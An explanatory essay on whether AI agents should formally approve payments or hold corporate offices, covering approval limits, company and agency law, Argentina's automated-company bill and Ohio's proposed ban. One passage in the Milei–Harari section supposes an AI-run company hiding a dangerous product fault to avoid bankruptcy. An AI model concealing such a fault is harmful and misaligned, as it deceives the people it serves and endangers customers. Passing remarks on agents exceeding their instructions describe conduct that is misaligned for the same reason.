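# Should AI agents hold formal sign-off authority inside organizations?

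## What sign-off authority is and how an AI agent could hold it

Sign-off authority is the recognised power to approve a decision so that it takes effect. In most organizations, a payment, refund, job offer or change to live software stays a proposal until someone with that power approves it, and the organization records who did. Until recently, the approver was nearly always human. Some organizations now let AI agents approve payments, code changes or refunds. These agents are AI systems that can take actions in an organization's systems as well as produce text. A few organizations have also given AI systems a board seat or an official title.

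Whether an AI agent should be named in the record as the approver of a decision is a narrower question than whether organizations should use AI to help them decide. An agent may do all the checking on an invoice, for example, while a manager is named as the approver. Critics fear that naming the agent instead lets the people around it avoid responsibility. Defenders reply that it makes the record more accurate about what happened, so that responsibility can fall on whoever set the agent up.

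### What a signature does

Under the University of Colorado's *Guidance on Fiscal Roles and Approval Authority*, anyone who signs a financial transaction declares that it meets the relevant criteria and can go ahead. The signer also claims the authority to sign and accepts personal accountability under a state statute. A single signature therefore allows an action to proceed, records that someone examined it, identifies who did, and exposes that person to consequences.

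Legal writers divide the functions of a signature a little differently. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, lists three main ones in *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009): identifying the signer, making certain that the signer was personally involved, and tying the signer to the content. *The Signature in Law*, from University of London Press, adds a cautionary function, since the formality of signing warns people to take care before they commit themselves. The warning presumably works because careless signers can face bad consequences.

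Releasing an action is the part of sign-off that software can do most easily. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets their internal control rules in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Under those rules, managers can confer authority by signature or by attaching capabilities to someone's login. An agent with the right login can send the money. Automatic release doesn't require modern AI. The University of Colorado automatically pays invoices of $5,000 or less on a standing purchase order after 30 days unless someone places a hold, and a human approver stays accountable for them.

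An agent can also examine transactions. The University of Connecticut's *Policy on Approval Authority for Financial Transactions* (2025) requires approvers to check that a transaction is accurate, reasonable and documented, that the budget can cover it, and that the goods arrived before the final payment. An agent can do most of these checks from records, but it cannot physically inspect a delivery. It can also leave a better record than a person does, because an organization can log its inputs, outputs and model version, while a manager's click doesn't show what the manager reviewed.

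How far to trust the examination is harder to settle. GAO regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a control framework that many companies follow. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is more cautious and advises these companies to treat the output of generative AI as claims that need validation, because such systems can be "confidently wrong". The two positions are compatible because a fixed rule that compares two numbers will not misread them, while a language model working from a bad scan might.

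A sign-off identifies an AI agent less fully than it identifies a person. A log can show that a certain software account approved a payment at 14:02, but the vendor may update the agent's model, or an employee may rewrite its instructions, while the account name stays the same. COSO therefore wants organizations to keep a version history of both the model and the instructions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), which covers electronic signatures, limits signatories to natural persons, meaning human beings. A company instead creates an electronic seal, which serves as evidence of a document's origin and integrity. An AI agent is neither a human nor a company, so under those definitions it could at most apply its company's seal.

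An agent cannot answer for a bad approval. GAO expects managers to enforce accountability through performance appraisals and disciplinary action, which have no effect on software. An organization can cut an agent's limit or switch it off to guard against a repeat, but the agent has no salary or career to lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes two substitutes. One is a reputation score that widens or narrows what an agent may do, and the other is a financial stake that the agent forfeits if it fails. Someone still has to fund that stake. The consequences therefore fall on a person or a company, and the main practical question is whether anyone decided beforehand who that would be.

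### Limits, delegation and segregation of duties

Organizations rarely grant sign-off authority without a ceiling. They publish a delegation-of-authority table, which sets out by job how much each person may approve. Chico State's *Delegation of Fiscal Authority*, from a public university in California, has five levels for purchases:

| Level | Typical holders | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | President | Unlimited |
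| 2 | Provost, vice presidents | $5 million |
| 3 | Deans, associate vice presidents | $500,000 |
| 4 | Department chairs, budget managers | $100,000 |
| 5 | Administrative support staff | $5,000 |

An AI agent with a $10,000 limit would rank between the support staff and the department chairs, but that ranking understates how much it could commit. Limits of this kind apply to each transaction and are implicitly based on a human pace of work. An agent that approves 500 invoices a day at up to $10,000 each could commit up to $5 million a day, which equals a vice president's limit. A sensible limit for an agent would cap the daily total as well as each transaction.

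Fixed ceilings also give people an incentive to split purchases to stay under them. The University of Auckland's *Financial Delegations Policy* forbids splitting a single commitment into two or more purchase orders or invoices. An agent that reviews invoices one at a time will not notice a split unless someone has built in a check for it.

Authority moves down such a table by delegation, in which a person gives a power to someone else but keeps the duty to supervise its use. At UConn, an approver who appoints a delegate remains accountable for every approval. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, likewise holds people who delegate tasks responsible for making sure the tasks are done properly, and expects approvers to understand what their approval means. According to GAO, an agency may hand a process to an outside contractor but keeps responsibility for the controls on it. These rules are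 mostly worded for human delegates. GAO, for instance, allows only "persons acting within the scope of their authority" to authorize transactions. But the principle also applies to software, because if a manager stays answerable after handing a power to a colleague or contractor, it is hard to see why handing it to a program would be different.

Segregation of duties is the other standard safeguard. Whoever requests or carries out a transaction may not also approve it, so a thief needs an accomplice and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. GAO calls for different people to authorize a transaction, record it, review it and handle the assets. The University of Colorado requires at least two people in every transaction. GAO concedes that segregation of duties cannot stop two employees who collude.

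AI agents can weaken the separation of duties. A single agent that reads an invoice, matches it to an order, approves it and sends the payment combines duties that a finance department would divide among several people. Splitting the work between two agents helps less if both run on the same model and miss the same errors. Anyone who can raise the agent's limit or loosen its matching rule can also, in effect, approve payments without being recorded as an approver. COSO therefore tells organizations to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output, and to require several people to approve any change to a threshold.

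### Four arrangements and one invoice

Suppose a fraudulent invoice for $8,000 reaches a company whose AI agent has a $10,000 approval limit. The invoice has a regular supplier's name and a real order number, but a new bank account. The agent finds that the amount and the order number match, and doesn't notice the fraud. Who is responsible for the loss depends on how the company has divided approval between the agent and its staff. There are four main ways to divide it.

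In the most familiar arrangement, the AI recommends and a human signs. The accounts payable manager sees a green tick and approves the payment, and the log records the manager's name. The manager could have stopped the payment by ringing the supplier about the new account, and is answerable for it. AI may still have changed the review a good deal, even though the formal procedure is the same. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves using only the AI's output, and so relies on it, from one who repeats the match on some or all of the items. A manager with three hundred payments to approve by five o'clock will rely on the output. The result is nominal approval, a human signature without real examination. Tomašev and colleagues warn of people who keep nominal authority over a decision but have no meaningful control, and who mainly serve to absorb the blame.

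Alternatively, the AI can approve within limits, under an accountable owner, a human who must answer for what the agent approves. Since $8,000 is below the limit, the payment goes out before any human has seen the invoice. The log shows the agent as approver and, say, the head of accounts payable as owner. The head had no chance to catch this fraudulent invoice on the day, but could have decided months earlier to send every change of bank details to a human, whatever the amount. Regular sampling afterwards might also catch the next fraud. The head therefore answers for the limit, the exceptions and the checks, not for a lapse of attention on the day. Tomašev and colleagues would place agents under tighter control where an action is hard to undo, as a transfer to a fraudster's account is.

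This only works if the owner is a particular person with real power over the agent. COSO asks for a named owner who is accountable and has the authority to make changes, yet its own sample entry for an invoice-reading tool lists the owner as "AP Ops", which is a department. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates accountability for using an agent's output from accountability for building and tuning the agent, and expects the two to merge as agents act more independently. Merging them makes one person accountable, which is useful after a fraud. But the same person then tunes the agent and answers for its results, which is hard to reconcile with COSO's advice on segregation of duties.

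Without a named human owner, the AI is the only named approver. The invoice and the loss are the same as before, but the log now lists only a software account. The person in finance who set the $10,000 limit and the person in IT who connected the agent to the bank could have stopped the payment, but neither was responsible for monitoring the agent. The company bears the loss, and nobody inside it is held accountable until an investigation assigns responsibility. By then, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

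Survey figures suggest that many workplaces could unintentionally end up with AI approvals that no one is accountable for. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* reports a 2025 survey of 2,025 US and UK office workers by the software company Asana, in which a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. ITPro also cites a Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Both figures concern AI at work in general and don't measure how many approvals lack an accountable owner.

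An AI can also hold a title without power. If the company announces an AI "chief procurement officer" but a human purchasing manager still releases every payment, the log lists the manager, who could have stopped the $8,000 payment and is accountable for it. The title causes harm when a supplier assumes that the AI officer vetted the account, or when the manager makes the excuse that "procurement" cleared the payment. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided, and a title guarantees neither. Even the AI board member in Kazakhstan has to be judged by what it can block or release.

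### The kinds of evidence

Legal texts can establish who may hold an office or approve a decision, and whom a court could hold liable, but they are poor evidence of whether people read what they sign. Bills and proposals for new law show what legislators and scholars want or fear, though many never take effect. Theory can show when an extra decision-maker would weaken a human's incentive to take care, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about what that human knows and stands to lose.

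Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause. A researcher can hold a decision constant, change only whether a human or a machine made it, and measure whom people blame, or plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. The participants usually have little at stake and no boss. Deployed systems, such as the software that already assigns and dismisses workers, involve real stakes, but without a comparison group it is difficult to say what would have happened under a human manager. Case reports of AI approvers and AI board members show that an arrangement is possible and sometimes how it failed, but not how common it is. Companies seeking publicity for their own arrangements often write these reports.

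## What company law says about AI directors, officers and delegates

People act for a company as directors, officers or delegates. Directors sit on the board, which has ultimate control of the business. Officers, such as the chief executive and the treasurer, run parts of it from day to day. Delegates approve payments, purchases and refunds using power the board has passed down, usually through an officer. The rules on who can serve are strictest for directors, who must be human beings in Delaware and Germany. The officer statutes in Delaware and California are vaguer, and a company can generally decide who or what approves an invoice.

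### Directors

Delaware matters most in the United States, because about 68% of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every member of a board to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot be a director of a Delaware company. It cannot sit on a board's audit or finance committee either, because section 141(c) reserves those seats for directors. Section 141(a) lets a company's charter give some of the board's powers to others, but only to a "person or persons".

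These rules restrict only formal authority. A board can ask an AI system for a recommendation on every item and follow it each time. The system would then have the real authority, even though it would not count toward the quorum or the majority and the directors would, in law, have made every decision.

The UK is less strict. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only that at least one director be a natural person. According to the Act's explanatory notes, "any legal person" can hold the other seats, including another company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a seat itself, but a company that acts on an AI system's decisions perhaps could. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal for an American limited liability company that has no human members and is controlled by an autonomous system. The company would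 be a legal person even though the software is not. If such a company took a seat on a British board, its AI system would in effect vote alongside at least one human.

Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 as part of a set of company transparency measures. Section 87 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* would repeal section 155 and require every director to be a natural person, unless ministers made an exception by regulation. An appointment that broke the new rule would be void, and the company would commit an offence by making it. But the government has brought the rule into force only "for specified purposes", and section 155 still applies.

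In Germany, section 76(3) of the stock corporation act allows only natural persons with full legal capacity to sit on the management board, which runs the company. The act on private limited companies restricts directors in the same way, according to a translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. Kazakhstan also has a natural-person rule, although a board there has an AI member.

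The German stock corporation act also suggests that one purpose of such rules is to ensure that courts can punish directors. It bars people from the management board for five years after a conviction for certain offences, such as failing to file for insolvency or giving false information about the company. A court can fine, imprison or disqualify a human director, but it has no comparable penalties for software. *Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025) rejects the usual justifications for the natural-person requirement and proposes amending it, but for now an AI system cannot lawfully be a director in any of these countries.

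### Officers

Delaware has no natural-person rule for officers. Section 142 leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or a board resolution, provided the company has enough officers to sign certain documents and one of them keeps the minutes. Since the legislature put the words "natural person" in section 141, a lawyer could argue that it left them out of section 142 on purpose. But the omission may mean only that one company can serve as an officer of another. Section 142 also provides for vacancies caused by an officer's death, so the drafters were probably thinking of people.

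Bishop (2023), in *Is There A President AI In Your Corporation's Future?*, finds a similar gap in California. Section 312 of the state's Corporations Code does not expressly require officers to be natural persons, but it allows "the same person" to hold several offices, which implies that an officer must be a person of some kind. Under section 18, "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. Bishop points out that courts usually read "includes" as introducing examples rather than a complete list, so the definition "perhaps" has room for a President AI. The argument would fail in Nevada, where the statute requires all officers to be natural persons.

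This reading is at most possible. Courts tend to extend an open list to things similar to those already on it. Human beings and corporations can both own property, make contracts and be sued. A partnership can too, so it would fit easily on the list, but an AI system can do none of these things. Much would also depend on that one word, because under the full section, which Public.Law reproduces as *Corporations Code section 312*, a company's president is also its general manager and chief executive unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise.

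Even if a statute allowed an AI system to be an officer, the job would still come with fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. Software could perform some of them. According to Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite*, the duty of care requires officers and directors to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before making a business decision. An AI treasurer could read every bank statement and loan agreement, which few human treasurers have time to do.

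The duty of loyalty requires officers to put the shareholders' interests above their own. Software has no financial interests of its own, but its developer does, and might design it to favour the developer's financial products. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) finds that computer science currently lacks an equivalent of the legal rules on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and argues that developers should build those rules into the training of AI agents.

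It is much harder for software to accept a fiduciary duty and answer for a breach of it. Under the definition Mojica uses, a fiduciary relationship requires the manager to accept the role and its obligations. An AI system could generate a letter of acceptance, but the letter would commit nobody, because the system has no money to pay damages or give back a profit. A company can accept an obligation and pay for breaking it, so a fiduciary must be a legal person but need not be human. In Delaware or California, a limited liability company controlled by an AI system might qualify as an officer where the system alone would not. But shareholders would recover little from that company after a loss unless someone had given it substantial funds.

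### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Most AI approvers hold no office. They work as delegates, and the law on delegates is mainly the law of agency, which American judges have developed case by case. The standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Desai and Riedl explain that both must agree to this and to the agent being under the principal's control. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, although an employee with sign-off authority is normally the company's agent.

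According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, which Powell quotes, software can be neither a principal nor an agent. Both must be persons, and a person in agency law is someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. The commentary classifies programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them.

Powell wants the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons for this purpose. The commentary limits its view of programs to the "present" and draws on a 2000 article about machines that simply follow their programming. Powell considers a system that can respond to events nobody anticipated different in kind. But volition was only part of the article's objection, which was also that a machine owes no duties, has no interests of its own and cannot take part in a lawsuit. Acting more independently does not enable an AI system to pay a judgment.

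In the law of agency, one principal controls one agent. *AI Agents are not ready* raises the more practical problem that control over an AI agent is spread across the company that trained the model, the developer who built a product on it, the suppliers of its tools and data, and the user. A finance department can write the agent's instructions, but it cannot inspect or change the underlying model. It has less control over the agent than it would have over a new clerk, who could at least explain what they had understood.

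Classifying an AI agent as an instrument helps keep responsibility with the company. If the agent were a separate legal person, the company could try to blame it, as employers sometimes blame an employee who has exceeded instructions. Because an instrument is not a legal person, the only other party the company might be able to blame is the supplier.

### How software can commit a company

Software has no legal authority of its own, but in nearly every US state a company cannot escape an order merely because a program approved it and no employee saw it. This rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law those states have adopted. The section appears in almost identical words in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* and in the West Virginia Code's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Two companies' electronic agents can form a contract "even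 if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human who knows, or has reason to know, that clicking a button will complete the deal. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law and does not settle what happens when the software makes a mistake.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. A fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside price data, and B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge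 counted. The majority looked at what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine lost because he had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out, and had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and the court relied on that when it looked to the programmer's state of mind. A language model may approve a deal that its developers never considered, so a court would learn much less from their state of mind. It might look instead at whoever set the agent's instructions and limits, who in many companies would be the accountable owner. *Quoine* does not go that far, but it shows that judges will look for a human mind behind an automated decision.

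In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that Air Canada would grant a bereavement discount after the trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal awarded compensation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot could make a contract, and it is a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts. Still, a company that wanted to blame its AI approver for a bad payment would need much the same argument that the tribunal rejected.

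Suppliers of AI systems may share the responsibility. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The alleged agent was Workday itself, which can pay damages, and not its software.

Suppose an AI agent with a $10,000 limit accepts an order for $12,000, and the supplier does not know about the limit. If a human purchaser had accepted it, a court would first consider actual authority, which covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent reasonably takes them to include. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss needs a document in a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when a $75 service was available, and probably has authority to do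 so because the boss set no budget and the job was urgent. A purchaser who knowingly breaks a $10,000 limit has no such excuse. The company might still have to honour the order because of apparent authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that this arises when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority to act for the principal.

These doctrines do not fit software exactly, because a program has no reasonable beliefs about its instructions. But a court would still have good reason to hold the company to the $12,000 order. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep profitable contracts and disown the rest, outsiders could never rely on an agent. The company also chose to let the software deal with suppliers, and only the company knew about the limit.

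Desai and Riedl would rely less on incentives and penalties for AI agents and more on APIs, the interfaces through which one program asks another to do something. A purchasing system that rejects an agent's orders above $10,000 would protect the company better than a written instruction not to exceed that amount, which the agent might misread.

### What stays with the board

These rules determine whether the company must pay an outsider. Whether a director or officer is then liable to the company for the loss depends on their own duties. In Delaware, the main one here is the duty of oversight, which comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Pierluigi Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to put any reporting or control system in place, or consciously fail to monitor the one they have.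 Either way, the claimant must show bad faith, such as a sustained failure of oversight or a deliberate disregard of warning signs. Courts look harder at risks critical to the company's business. In the *McDonald's* case, the Delaware court extended the duty to officers, each within their own area. A chief financial officer therefore has a duty to oversee the payment system, whether people or software approve the payments.

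Bad faith is difficult to prove. Mojica imagines a board whose AI system flags only 40% of illegal kickbacks, and concludes that the directors could escape liability. Matera agrees that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them. But signs that the system is failing also count as warnings. If the number of alerts drops sharply, or a whistleblower reports something the system missed, directors who do nothing are at greater risk of liability. Mojica wants Delaware's legislators to reform the law, while Matera thinks the existing duty is adequate if boards review their AI systems and document their reviews. Under current law, a board that never checks on its AI approver is at greater risk than one that checks and makes an honest mistake.

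Directors elsewhere may face a stricter standard. Blycha and colleagues, who draw largely on Australian and British law, argue that directors cannot excuse themselves by saying that an AI agent behaved unpredictably. Published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. In their view, a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without limiting its authority and being able to revoke it. They are promoting a registration system for AI agents that would provide both safeguards, which gives them an interest in a strict reading, but their argument about foreseeability is still sound.

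Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors can also rely on any other person for matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise, if the person was selected with reasonable care. Mojica argues that an AI system doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since it is not an officer, an employee, a committee or an expert who can bear responsibility. A post on JD Supra raises the same doubt about California's version, where protection for relying on an AI-generated report could depend on whether "person" includes AI.

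Directors can avoid part of the problem by relying on company records, which presumably include an AI agent's payment log. They can also rely on an officer's report, as when the chief financial officer reviews the agent's output and presents it to the board. Matera warns, however, that section 141(e) may offer little protection to a board that hands oversight to an AI system and never reconsiders that decision. The section also covers only directors and members of board committees, so a chief financial officer who trusted the same output would need a different defence.

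### Applying the rules to a payment approver

In the earlier example of the fraudulent $8,000 invoice, the only directors and officers are humans. The AI agent that approved the invoice needs no legal status, and nothing in Delaware's corporation statute prevents the company from giving it a $10,000 approval limit. Legally, the company made the payment. Whatever name is in the approval log, the company cannot treat the agent as a separate wrongdoer, and it probably still owes the real supplier $8,000.

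Inside the company, the log matters more, because it names the head of accounts payable as the agent's accountable owner. The chief financial officer has a duty of oversight under *McDonald's*, but missing a single fraud would fall far short of bad faith. The claim would be much stronger if staff had reported five similar frauds and the chief financial officer had still let the agent approve payments to new bank accounts. The directors are further removed and would have little to fear from one $8,000 loss, though payment controls would deserve closer attention from a bank's board, because they are critical to its business.

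Company law therefore allows a company to make the AI agent the only named approver without appointing an accountable owner. That choice creates legal risk mainly in extreme cases. For example, if the agent approved most of the company's spending and nobody monitored it, a claimant could argue that the company had no control system at all.

### Applying the rules to a treasurer

Suppose the board goes further and appoints the AI agent as treasurer, with power to move cash between accounts and arrange short-term loans. In Nevada, the appointment would violate the officer statute. In Delaware, no express rule forbids it, but a court could well decide that software cannot hold an office whose duties it cannot accept. The agent's transactions might bind the company anyway, because UETA applies to electronic agents whatever their title. Some tasks would still need a human, such as certifying accounts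 where the law requires a named officer to do so.

The title would matter most after a large loss. A human treasurer who had ignored warning signs could face a claim under *McDonald's*, but an AI treasurer could not. If the agent reported to the chief financial officer, a claimant could sue that officer instead. If it reported directly to the board, the company might have no officer clearly responsible for its cash.

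The appointment could also give the directors a better defence. Section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance on reports from "any of the corporation's officers", and its conditions about expertise and careful selection apply only to reports from other persons. If a court accepted the AI agent as an officer, directors who relied on its reports could claim protection they might not have had if the same software lacked the title. Shareholders would have one fewer person to hold responsible, and the people who remained would be harder to sue. A Delaware company can avoid this with bylaws that require a human treasurer and make that person responsible for supervising the agent.

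## Bills and proposals to admit or bar AI officers

Legislators and scholars have begun to propose changes to these rules, but they disagree about whether to give AI systems more authority or less. President Javier Milei's government in Argentina wants to legalise companies run by AI agents, and a few American law-review articles propose giving AI systems a vote on the board. A state representative in Ohio wants to void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. The Argentine and Ohio bills were both in committee at last report, so they show their sponsors' hopes and fears but not how such rules would work.

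### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Milei's government sent Congress its bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. According to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would let a company do business through AI agents, without employees, if its name included the word "Automated". It would also create a type of company modelled on the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. A DAO's rules run as code on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers. The code makes the decisions in some DAOs, while members vote on them in others.

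The DAO-type company would not need human shareholders, but Article 260 of the bill allows only human beings to administer it. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) adds that a human representative must act for the company wherever the law requires a person's signature, and that it needs a human compliance officer if money-laundering rules apply.

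The bill seems to have been less strict about other automated companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text let companies use AI for administrative decisions without specifying that a human must be responsible. It reports that DAOs could also run without humans, which is hard to reconcile with article 260.

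Under the bill, the promoter, who signs the founding document of a DAO-type company, has unlimited liability for obligations taken on while setting it up. This liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. From then on, the company's own assets cover its debts and any damage its code causes, so The Next Web's description of the bill as keeping a human "on the hook" for the company's debts is true only for the short time before registration. An administrator is liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, by abusing their powers, or by breaking the law, the bylaws or the company's instructions.

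If the AI agent that paid the fraudulent $8,000 invoice worked for a registered company of this type, the real supplier could claim $8,000 from the company. But if the company had no money, no human would have to pay the supplier instead. The administrator would be liable only for their own wrongdoing, such as ignoring an instruction to have a person check every new bank account. Ordinary limited companies work in much the same way, but they usually have more people who might notice the fraud.

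The Senate's general legislation committee opened its debate on 24 June. Alejandro Ramírez, the official in charge of the companies inspectorate, said the reform leaves civil and criminal liability unchanged (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The opposition wanted firmer rules on responsibility and on tracing decisions (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*), and the meeting ended without a committee report.

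The government gave way on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them and spoke of "concrete, physical, human" control. But she also said that the administrative body should include at least one suitably qualified legal person, which could be another company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise says that the responsible party could be a human or a legal person. If the final text allows this, one automated company might be able to supervise another. Requiring a human at the top of the chain would prevent that, but the government had not yet published its wording.

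On 20 August the bill was still in committee, and the government did not expect a floor vote before the second week of September. Some of the resistance has little to do with AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, for example, the provincial Senado de Corrientes raises concerns about how several articles would affect the provinces' powers.

The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), would also let companies operate through AI without employees and with limited liability, but it deals with responsibility much more directly. Each company would need at least one permanent compliance officer, a human living in Argentina, who answers for the automated system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days,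 the company would lose its limited liability for obligations that arose during the vacancy, and the administrators and any shareholders who tolerated the vacancy would have to pay those obligations themselves.

That penalty gives investors a reason to keep the post filled, but it doesn't ensure that the officer has any real authority. A company could hire someone with few assets and no access to the AI system, mainly to take the blame. The bill also creates a voluntary register of important AI systems. If a company registers its systems and keeps the entries up to date, the law presumes that its compliance officer has been diligent unless someone proves otherwise. An officer could therefore gain some protection without having examined a single decision. A more useful provision requires companies to keep records from which a court can reconstruct important automated decisions.

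### Prison, bankruptcy and deterrence

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, publicly objected to the Argentine plan. In The Next Web's summary, he argued that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). They disagree mainly about whether anything can deter a corporate decision-maker that cannot go to prison.

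Milei thinks Harari contradicts himself. By Milei's account, Harari claims that an AI system will be reckless because nobody can imprison it, but also that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei argues that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI system, it has more at stake than a human executive, who risks only prison. He expects AI-run companies to be more cautious than human-run ones and to stay strictly within the law.

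Harari's two claims are compatible, though, because avoiding bankruptcy and obeying the law are different aims. Suppose an automated company is about to run out of cash and finds a dangerous fault in its product. Announcing the fault would bankrupt the company at once, while hiding it might keep the company in business for another year. An AI system that did everything it could to avoid bankruptcy would hide the fault. A human manager would feel the same pressure, but could go to prison for hiding the fault. Milei's argument works better for a rich company, which has a lot to lose from a lawsuit.

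Both men also assume that an AI agent would try to keep its company in business. That would depend on its training and instructions. An agent told to maximise this quarter's sales might ignore the risk of bankruptcy next year. As reported, neither man offers evidence of how AI agents behave when a company is close to failure, and The Next Web notes that no jurisdiction has tried AI-run companies at scale.

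Milei points out that humans cheat too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the collapse of Enron, the American energy company that hid its debts. But American courts sent several Enron executives to prison, including its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. The US could keep the corporate form partly because it could punish the people who had abused it. Milei promises that AI-run companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. Courts could fine or dissolve an AI-run company, and they could still imprison people who set one up to commit fraud. But if the company caused serious harm that no human intended, there might be no manager to prosecute.

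Milei is more persuasive about compensation. A company has assets, and someone cheated by an AI agent would be better off with a claim on them than with no claim. He argues that if AI-run businesses are riskier than others, it matters even more that victims can identify which assets they can seize.

But victims would otherwise usually have a claim against whoever deployed the agent. If that person can move the agent into a company with limited liability, the victim may recover less. Milei's argument fits best where an AI agent has no identifiable person behind it, but people who want to stay anonymous are also the least likely to register a company.

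Milei and Harari also discussed the Dutch East India Company, to which Milei had earlier compared his plan. Harari recalled that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company an army, territory to govern and the right to make treaties. His answer is sound, because nobody proposes to give an automated company any of these.

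### Ohio's ban

*H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in the Ohio General Assembly's 2025–2026 session, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would bar them from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or partnership, and any attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect. The bill's proposed ban on marrying an AI system has attracted more publicity.

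In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Claggett argues that courts should be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." The bill's text is narrower than the article's description, which has it barring AI from any decision-making role in a company. An AI agent that approves invoices up to $10,000 and has no title probably doesn't hold a role similar to an officer's or director's. If the company called it the "accounts payable manager", a court might have to decide whether the bill covers job titles as well as formal positions.

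The ban would matter more for the AI treasurer in the earlier example. Directors could not argue in their defense that they had relied on an officer's report, because the AI would not legally be an officer. The bill has no rule on payments and loans that the AI system had already approved, but these would probably still bind the company under Ohio's version of UETA.

The bill makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm it causes, even when someone misuses it. Owners must also properly oversee any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. A supplier's claim that the system is "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not excuse them. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the design or instructions causes the harm.

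Some of these definitions are loose. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, so a developer might be liable as an owner even when the product has no defect. It is also unclear whether an owner who took every reasonable precaution would have a defence. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, called the liability rules "an existential risk" for developers and argued that product liability law already covers bad design. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, disagreed that existing law covers it, because that law generally doesn't treat software as a product. He agreed with TechNet that the definition of AI is too broad, and noted that it would include spellcheck.

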